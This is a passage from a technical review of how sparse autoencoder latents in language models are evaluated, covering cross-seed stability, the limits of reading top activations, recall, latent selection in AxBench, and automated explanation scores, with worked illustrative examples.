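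The first two metrics were designed for individual latents, so they were at a disadvantage when Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole dictionaries. CKNNA's result is less surprising given that an untrained encoder is a random transformation of the image's vector, and such transformations can preserve distances well. A high CKNNA shows that the code preserves the model's geometry, which it can do without any latent standing for a concept.

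### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Matching latents to concepts requires labels. Without labels, researchers can still test whether a second training run finds the same latents. They train two dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. If the latents correspond to something definite in the model, the two dictionaries should contain mostly the same latents.

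Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,405 in another. Researchers usually compare the latents' decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They then need a rule for pairing the latents.

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses the best one-to-one pairing. For dictionaries with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

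$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where *M* ranges over all one-to-one pairings and *n* is the number of latents in the smaller dictionary. The absolute value means that exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, but it is slow for wide dictionaries. A cheaper alternative gives each latent its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, even if several latents end up with the same one.

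The table shows made-up similarities between three latents from run A and three from run B. Latents A1 and A2 both resemble B1, as they might if run A had split a concept that run B kept whole.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

With nearest-neighbor matching, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. The average similarity is 0.90, and all three latents have a match above 0.7. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B1, which leaves B2 for A2. The MCC is 0.73, and only two of the three latents have a match above 0.7. Nearest-neighbor matching also depends on which run one starts from. From run B, B2's nearest neighbor is A2 at 0.40, so only two of the three latents have a match above 0.7.

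In practice, this choice has mattered little for dictionaries of equal width. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules produced almost identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 is complete agreement). The rules could differ more between dictionaries of different widths, because one-to-one pairing leaves some of the wider dictionary's latents without a partner.

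### How many latents do two training runs share?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that separate training runs share far fewer latents than many researchers had hoped. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then matched latents between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. Two latents counted as shared only if both matchings paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

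Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest available partner in another run fired on single characters or fragments inside words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

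Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained seven designs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and measured the MCC between runs, which reached about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries. In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues (2025) reply to Paulo and Belrose, granting that perfect agreement on every latent is hard to achieve. They argue that suitable training can make agreement much higher, and that even a merely pragmatic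 decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect dictionaries to agree. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly from at most *k* latents, and no two combinations of *k* latents produce the same vector. If the data contain enough different combinations, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Real dictionaries do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify the condition on the data for a real language model.

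The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is a share above a cutoff, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. But scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must have been below 0.72. Their dictionaries were also twice as wide as Song and colleagues' and came from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest MCC, so 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve rather than how a typical dictionary scores.

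Overlap seems to depend heavily on dictionary width. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Consistent with this, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* retrained a dictionary with only 15 latents five times, and an average of 93% of the latents matched one-to-one with a similarity above 0.7.

The latents in that 2025 paper describe whole sentences of a model's reasoning instead of single tokens, so width may not be the only reason for the high figure. Song and colleagues also found that the average similarity of matched latents rose with how often they fired, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. A wide dictionary has room for many rare latents, which two runs are least likely to share.

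### What counts as the same

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They took one dictionary as a reference and checked how often each of its latents had a nearest neighbor with a similarity of at least 0.7 in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that two dictionaries share three quarters of their latents on average, that only half of all latents are reproducible, or that nine in ten reappear in more than 5% of dictionaries.

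Raising the cutoff lowers the share of latents that pass it, especially when many pairs lie near it. In one pair of runs from Song and colleagues, 83% of matched latents had a similarity above about 0.58, and lowering the cutoff to 0.34 would raise that only to 92%. Most pairs were either close matches or clear mismatches, as Paulo and Belrose also found. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a much stricter cutoff of 0.9 and found that only about 20% of latents had a match between seeds. Those dictionaries had trained on about 200 million activations, against a billion for most of Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, and the share was still rising, so the low figure probably reflects short training as well as the strict cutoff.

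Longer training does not remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared leveled off at about 8%.

Shared initial weights can also inflate the match rate. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed. Matches between those dictionaries may therefore be partly due to their identical initial weights.

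Researchers must also decide which latents to count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder directions are almost unrelated, because these have usually collapsed during training. Including them lowers the average, and some designs produce more of them than others.

This may help explain why studies differ on which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in dictionaries that use the older ReLU design than in TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable. At similar sparsity, 81% of ReLU latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% of TopK latents, although the ReLU dictionary reconstructed activations less well. But Song and colleagues found that TopK had the higher MCC. Their ReLU dictionaries had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which pulled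 the average down. The studies also used different models and training recipes, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

### When a group matches but its members do not

Groups of latents from two dictionaries can represent the same thing even when the individual latents don't match. Suppose a model represents several related properties in a plane within its activation space. One training run might learn latents pointing north and east in that plane, and another might learn latents pointing northeast and southeast. No latent from one run would have a similarity above 0.71 with any latent from the other, but both pairs span the same plane.

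Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The latents that rarely reappeared were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned nearly the same space from run to run. To check that such a mechanism could produce unstable latents, they built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a shared plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

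These latents fail under one-to-one matching but pass when whole subspaces are compared, and neither result shows whether they are interpretable. If each latent's direction depends on the seed, a description of one such latent reflects an arbitrary way of dividing the plane. The plane may still be meaningful, but a person would have to interpret it as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises in this way.

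Having more latents than true features can also lower agreement between runs without making the latents wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, dictionaries had 160 latents for 80 true features. Their MCC was 0.95 against the true features but 0.77 between runs, partly because the first score includes only the 80 best-matching latents, while the second includes all 160, each paired with a latent from the other run.

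### Similar directions and similar firing

Cosine similarity compares the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, but does not directly measure when they fire. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured both. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few items on a fixed list of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, wider dictionaries then recover more of this list, beginning with the most common features. If so, the latents of a narrow dictionary should largely reappear in wider ones.

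To test this, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every wider dictionary, with a cutoff of 0.7. The table gives the share of persistent latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, matched first by the cosine similarity of their directions and then by the correlation of their activations across many texts.

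| | Gemini embedding model | Nemotron embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Activations | 59.7% | 66.4% |

Matching latents by activations instead of directions lowers the share by 13 percentage points for one model and 3 for the other. It also changes which model looks more stable.

In one of their examples, a latent for words beginning with "a" in the dictionary with 131,072 latents fires on 95% of test cases beginning with "ab". A latent in the dictionary with 2,048 has almost the same direction but fires on only 24% of those cases, because a separate latent handles "ab". Comparing the two latents only by direction would miss these large gaps in when the narrower dictionary's latent fires.

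Peng and colleagues' 70% figure is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, although Peng and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that dictionaries are unstable. They start from the narrow dictionary, whose latents tend to represent common features, and look for each one in wider dictionaries, whereas Paulo and Belrose count every latent in a wide dictionary, including the rare ones. The Gemini dictionary has about 3,000 persistent latents, which is only 2% of the number of latents in the widest dictionary. Both results are consistent with training that reliably finds a core of common features but varies in which other features it finds.

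Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and the pairing rule made little difference to how many directions matched. The share that matched was 26% to 59% when they made as many one-to-one pairs as possible, and 25% to 57% when they accepted only pairs in which neither latent had another candidate above the cutoff.

The cutoff mattered much more in comparisons between dictionaries for the two different models. Directions in one model's space have no meaning in the other's, so only activations can be compared. Lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 increased the number of latents the widest dictionaries had in common from about 11,000 (8% of the total) to about 27,000 (21%).

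## What do a latent's strongest activations show about it?

Reading the texts on which a latent fires most strongly is a much easier way to judge it than computing F1, which requires labeled data, or checking whether it reappears in a second training run. If the texts share a topic, the reader names the latent after that topic. Researchers also start with a concept, run the model on examples of it, and look for the latent that fires most strongly.

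Researchers can read the texts that activate a latent most strongly to describe that latent, or use activations to choose a latent for a concept they already have in mind. Either method can fail when the other doesn't. A latent can have very clear top examples and still be a poor detector of the concept they suggest. A dictionary can also contain a good detector that researchers miss because their selection rule is poor.

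### Clean at the top, mixed below

Templeton and colleagues show excerpts from the 20 texts that most activate each latent they present. Latent B from the earlier example would probably look excellent in this display. It fires on 20,000 tokens, 9,000 of them correctly, and only 1,000 of the correct firings are in the weaker half. Suppose its 200 strongest firings are all correct.

| Latent B's firings | Number | On the concept | Precision |
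|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 1% | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Rest of the stronger half | 9,800 | 7,800 | 0.80 |
| Fainter half | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| All | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0.45 |

The 20 texts that activate the latent most strongly would all contain the concept. In a random sample of 20 firings, about nine would contain it, and the chance that all 20 would is about one in nine million.

Latent A would also pass, and with better reason, since its precision is 0.98. But it misses 7,050 of the concept's 10,000 tokens, and none of these can appear in a list of its strongest activations. The list could look the same for a latent that fired on only 200 of the concept's tokens and nothing else, which would have a recall of 0.02. Reading top examples therefore tests precision among the strongest activations and gives no information about recall.

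*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a latent whose strong and weak activations differ, taken from a model that sorts texts into topics such as world news and business. At its strongest, the latent fires on words like "bombs" and "weapons", mostly in passages about nuclear arms. At lower activations, it fires on "troops", on "threat", and on "states" in a passage about creating autonomous states. The paper describes this pattern as common. Someone who read only the top examples would call it a nuclear weapons latent. The weaker activations might be noise, or the latent might track international conflict in general, with nuclear weapons as its clearest case.

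### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about top examples, and it predates sparse autoencoders for language models. It studied single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates, and among sentences from novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have described the neuron confidently, but each collection would have led to a different description.

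To find out how common this was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four text collections. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons or one of 33 random directions in the model's activation space, and 29 sets contained random sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random. Both annotators of a set found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

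Arbitrary directions had patterns in their top examples as often as neurons did, so a shared pattern was not evidence that a neuron stood for anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbors, so they share a topic even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different cluster in each collection.

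A few unusual sentences made this worse. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted without them. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with individual averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

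The 80% and 82% figures do not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so a researcher can always find its top ten. A latent is zero on most inputs, so a researcher can sample from all the inputs that activate it. But reading only the top texts gives up this advantage, and taking them from a single dataset repeats the mistake that Bolukbasi and colleagues warn against.

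### Reading the whole range

Bricken and colleagues designed their 2023 evaluation to avoid this problem, which they saw as a weakness of their earlier work. They warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone reads their weaker activations. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. One author then scored the intervals without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The score measured the author's confidence in the description, how specific it was, and how well the examples fitted it.

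The sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, but latents scored much higher than neurons. The median interval for latents scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Intervals of strong activation fitted the descriptions better than intervals of weak activation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent would behave this way if its direction were slightly off from the ideal one.

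Sampling each interval equally still does not measure a latent's overall precision. Most of its firings may well be weak, in which case equal sampling gives the strong ones more weight than their share of firings. This would overstate the precision of a latent like the Arabic one described earlier, which is far more precise at strong activations than at weak ones.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents on how well they fitted the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations all fitted well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The team had chosen these four latents because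 their descriptions were simple, so the results don't show how well a typical latent's activations would fit its description.

Templeton and colleagues list several explanations for the weaker matches. A latent's strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent might respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. The dictionary might also separate features imperfectly, or the written description might be slightly wrong. They are not very concerned about weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's behavior most. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain what the model does, but weak activations matter more when a latent is used as an alarm, because each one is a false alarm unless the threshold excludes it.

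Researchers can also test a description on texts they write themselves. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in ordinary English, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so it was not limited to typos in code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though they had not shown that it covers every kind.

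### Texts on which the latent should have fired

Even samples from the whole range of activation include only texts on which the latent fires. To estimate recall, a researcher needs texts that contain the concept, chosen without using the latent's activations. Templeton and colleagues found recall hard to estimate rigorously and settled for a basic check. They ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every case.

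Two months later, the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a larger test of the same four latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. Too few snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, mostly did not fire anywhere in the snippets that contained their concept, even when the rating was very high. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibers in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

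These latents had done well on strong activations, so their low recall shows how little top examples reveal about recall. The cause of the low recall is less clear. The brain sciences latent's top examples were mostly casual discussions of books and courses, so it may represent something like that instead of neuroscience in general. If so, the description is too broad and the latent has missed nothing. Anthropic found other latents that fired on some of the missed tokens, including one that fired very close to the word "brain", but could not account for every clear instance of the concepts this way.

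Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* describes the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. A "flower" latent might fire on a description of one flower but not another, either because the latent does not capture the concept precisely or because the description is not precise enough.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by having a language model imitate a latent's own examples instead of working from a description. They search two million tokens of text for places where the latent fires and collect 15 examples, each with ten tokens of context on either side. Ten are the latent's strongest, and five come from a random draw that favors stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar texts, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it. In early trials, also giving the model an automatically written description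 made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

This test can distinguish two explanations for latent A's low recall. If A cleanly covers one part of the concept and other latents cover the rest, the new texts will resemble A's part, and A's sensitivity will be close to 1. If A misses seven cases in ten for no identifiable reason, its sensitivity will be about 0.3.

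To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, the team showed people a latent's examples together with one more text, without revealing where it came from. Sixty-two of these texts were imitations on which the latent had failed to fire. People judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts on which the latent did fire, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. The sample was small and covered only latents with high automated scores, but the results suggest that most of the failures were due to the latent rather than to poor imitations.

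The team ran the test on dictionaries from Gemma Scope. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The share of new texts on which a latent failed to fire roughly doubled as width grew sixteenfold. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven dictionary designs the team tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka, which was meant to reduce the problems of wide dictionaries. At a fixed width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had somewhat higher sensitivity.

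The exclusions described earlier removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the comparison between widths covers only part of each dictionary. If the excluded latents are less reliable than the others, the true decline is steeper than the averages show. Most of the 15 examples are the ones that activate a latent most strongly, so the new texts probably resemble its central cases, on which it is most likely to fire.

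Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a latent fired (−0.06) and only weakly correlated with its automated explanation score (0.24). Researchers who already have that score would therefore learn something new by measuring sensitivity.

The design of the dictionary can also make a latent unreliable. A TopK dictionary keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, so rewording a sentence can silence a latent by raising the scores of others, even if its own score stays the same. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests TopK latents on paraphrases and warns that a brittle latent can look coherent in its top examples but fail on equivalent wording. The paper considers it a warning sign when a large share of inputs have almost no margin at the cutoff.

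### Choosing a latent by how strongly it fires

A researcher looking for a particular concept's latent has to search among thousands or millions. Templeton and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet on a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activation on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether the description specifically picked out the concept. They found latents this way for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their widest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

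The 60% depends partly on the selection rule. Ranking latents by raw activation favors those whose activations are usually high. Suppose a latent for British place names typically fires at 10, while a latent for the borough of Hackney never exceeds 4. If five broader latents fire above 4, the Hackney latent is left off the list, and the borough counts as missing. It would help to divide each activation by the latent's maximum, as Anthropic did a few months later when weighting its evaluation results. A latent could also be missing because the model combines others to express the same thing. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

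### What AxBench says about selection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on how much the selection rule matters, because it applied two rules to the same dictionaries. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each concept, which served as positive examples. Most negative examples were ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study, but the test set also included harder ones that used a related word in a different sense.

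One rule picks the latent whose label supplied the concept. The other scores every latent on 144 labeled training texts and picks the one that best separates positive from negative, regardless of the latent's own label. Both choices are then evaluated on the same held-out texts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

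| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latent chosen by its written label | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen from labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Difference between the average positive and negative activation | 0.942 |

Most of the poor score for latents chosen by label comes from the selection rather than the dictionary. In the second row, choosing a different latent from the same dictionary closes 0.222 of the 0.245 gap to the linear probe, or about nine tenths. If the comparison had included only latents chosen by label, readers would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that the dictionaries contain no good detectors for most of these concepts.

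Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But a latent with a correct label can also score poorly if it fires on only some cases of the concept, because the test texts express the concept in general. The two scores do not distinguish a wrong label from low recall.

The score of 0.917 is also less impressive because a classifier that only counts words did nearly as well, so vocabulary alone can separate most of the texts. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-counting classifier's performance to statistical biases in machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and another model wrote most of the negative ones, so some of the latents chosen from these examples may respond partly to GPT-4o-mini's style. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the harder negatives, which limits the advantage of responding to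 style but may not remove it.

Using labeled examples to select a latent also gives up one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders, that they need no labels. Someone with 144 labeled texts can train a probe on them and do slightly better. Barez and colleagues cite *AxBench* as evidence that probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, and recommend supervised methods for concepts known in advance and sparse autoencoders for exploration. That advice holds under either selection rule, but the probe's lead falls from 0.245 to 0.023 when the latent is selected using labeled examples.

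Even the best selection rule is limited by what a single latent can do. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared latents with ordinary probes on a model that predicts protein structure. The best single latent had an F1 of 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, two common shapes in proteins, while a probe had 0.85 and 0.82. But in the trunk, one of the model's two main parts, a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1, so the dictionary had kept nearly all the information but spread it over many latents. In the other part, the figure was about 82%, so the dictionary itself may have lost some information there.

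In *AxBench*, improving how latents were selected for detection did not make them better at steering the model's output. However, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better steering with its own supervised method of choosing and labeling latents.

### One maximum over many tokens

Latents fire on tokens, but the labels in *AxBench* apply to whole texts, so each text needs a single score. A common solution is to take the latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. A long text then gives the latent many chances to fire by mistake. If it fires wrongly on a share *q* of tokens, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a text of *n* tokens without the concept is

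$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Latent B fires wrongly on about 1.1% of tokens that lack the concept, and latent A on about 0.005%.

| Length of text | Latent A fires wrongly | Latent B fires wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.005% | 1.1% |
| 10 tokens | 0.05% | 11% |
| 128 tokens | 0.6% | 76% |
| 1,000 tokens | 5% | almost 100% |

Errors tend to cluster in certain texts, so the true figures for long texts would be lower. Raising the threshold also lowers the figures. If latent B counts as firing only when its activation is in the upper half of its range, its figure for 128 tokens drops from 76% to 23%.

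Taking the maximum also hides misses. If a text contains the concept on five tokens, latent A needs to fire on only one of them, which raises its recall from 0.30 per token to about 0.83 per text. On a test set of 128-token texts, half of them with five such tokens, latent A would have an F1 of 0.90 and latent B 0.72. When scored on single tokens, half of which carried the concept, A had 0.46 and B had 0.94. Like reading top examples, taking the maximum therefore favors latents whose strongest activations rarely occur outside the concept.

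Wu and colleagues use each latent's maximum activation when they choose latents from labeled examples. For the final detection scores, their method section also specifies the maximum, but their results section describes an average over tokens. Unlike the maximum, an average gives a low score to a latent that fires strongly on only one relevant token in a long text. The pooling rule could therefore account for some of the difference between the detectors.

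In its test of 128-token snippets, Anthropic counted a latent as detecting a concept if it fired anywhere in the snippet. By that standard, a latent that fired at random on 1% of tokens would count as detecting any concept in about 72% of snippets. This makes it more striking that the three showcased latents often failed to fire. It may also help explain why some of the latents that fired on the most snippets had little specifically to do with the concept.

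## What does an automated explanation score measure?

A dictionary with a million latents is too large for people to read through, so researchers have language models describe the latents and test the descriptions. One model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Another model, the judge, reads the description and predicts whether the latent fires on texts that the first model was not given. The automated explanation score measures how well these predictions match the latent's activations. It needs no labeled concepts, which makes it a popular way to compare dictionaries. But the score depends heavily on the choice of test texts, and with the usual choice, a latent can miss most cases of its concept and still score close to 1.

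### From simulated activations to yes-or-no answers

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It then used each description to estimate how strongly the neuron would activate on every token of some test passages. Their score, which researchers now call the simulation score, is the correlation between the estimated activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all tokens:

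$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match up to scale, and 0 means no relationship. Doubling every estimate leaves the score unchanged, so the judge only needs to get the pattern right.

Half of the test passages were those that activated the neuron most, and half were random. A judge can therefore get credit just by telling the two groups apart.

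In a sample of 400 of these neurons, GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated that predicting 1 on every token of the five top passages and 0 on all other tokens would have scored 0.227. GPT-4 was not told which passages these were, but the comparison shows how much of the score can come from recognizing the right passages without identifying the right tokens.

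Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the estimates with yes-or-no answers. They reasoned that a latent is silent on almost all text, so predicting when it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. Their pipeline runs the model on ten million tokens and gives Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts on which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked. Llama writes a description, and a judge then uses it in one of two main tests:

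- In detection, the judge reads unmarked excerpts and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the description.

A description can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it identifies the right word but not the context in which the latent fires. Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents with either test costs about $600 to $700, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

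To see whether the scores matched human opinion, the team had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

SAEBench uses a version of detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test set of 14 texts for each latent: the two that activate the latent most strongly, two from a random draw that favors stronger activations, and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so the useful part of the scale runs from there to 1. The cutoff of 0.9 that Tian and colleagues used to select well-described latents allows one mistake in 14.

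### Why missed cases barely count

Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 excerpts where the latent fires and 100 where it does not. To see which latents score well on such a balanced test, suppose that latents A and B from the earlier example are both described by the labeled concept, that the test items are single tokens, and that the judge always recognizes the concept. Any errors then come from the mismatch between the latent and the concept.

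| | Correct on firing samples | Correct on silent samples | Balanced score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 98.3% | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Latent B | 45.0% | 99.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The balanced score ranks latents A and B in the opposite order from F1. Latent A misses 7,050 of the concept's 10,000 tokens, but these make up only 0.7% of the 997,000 tokens on which it does not fire. A random sample of 100 such tokens would contain fewer than one missed case on average. Latent B's false alarms make up 55% of its firings, and the judge gets every one wrong.

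For a rare concept, the balanced score is close to (1 + *P*)/2, where *P* is the latent's precision. Recall has almost no effect on the score. A latent that fired on only 200 of the concept's 10,000 tokens and on nothing else would score 0.995.

Longer test items weaken this effect for common concepts. If the items are 32-token excerpts and the concept's tokens are spread evenly through the text, about a fifth of the excerpts where A does not activate contain a missed case. A then scores 0.89 and B scores 0.78. But the example concept appears on one token in a hundred, which is common compared with what most latents respond to. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical latent activates in less than 0.01% of contexts.

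Paulo and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both found that wider dictionaries tend to get higher explanation scores, and the same calculation may help explain why. If widening a dictionary splits a broad latent into several precise ones, each can score well even if it covers little of the original concept.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two checks that expose this weakness, one that removes some of a concept's labels and one that adds labels to random inputs. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the 1% of tokens that its description covers, so its balanced score is 1. The score falls to 0.75 if a narrower description covers only half of those tokens, but only to 0.995 if a broader one covers all of them plus an equal number of others. Balanced sampling therefore hardly penalizes a description that is too broad.

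### How other samples would change the score

The table shows how the scores of latents A and B would change with other test sets, still assuming a perfect judge and single tokens.

| Test set | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Random firings and random silent tokens | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Strongest 1% of firings and random silent tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fainter half of firings and random silent tokens | at least 0.98 | 0.55 |
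| SAEBench's mix of 14 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Random firings and silent tokens from related passages | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept | 0.65 | 0.94 |

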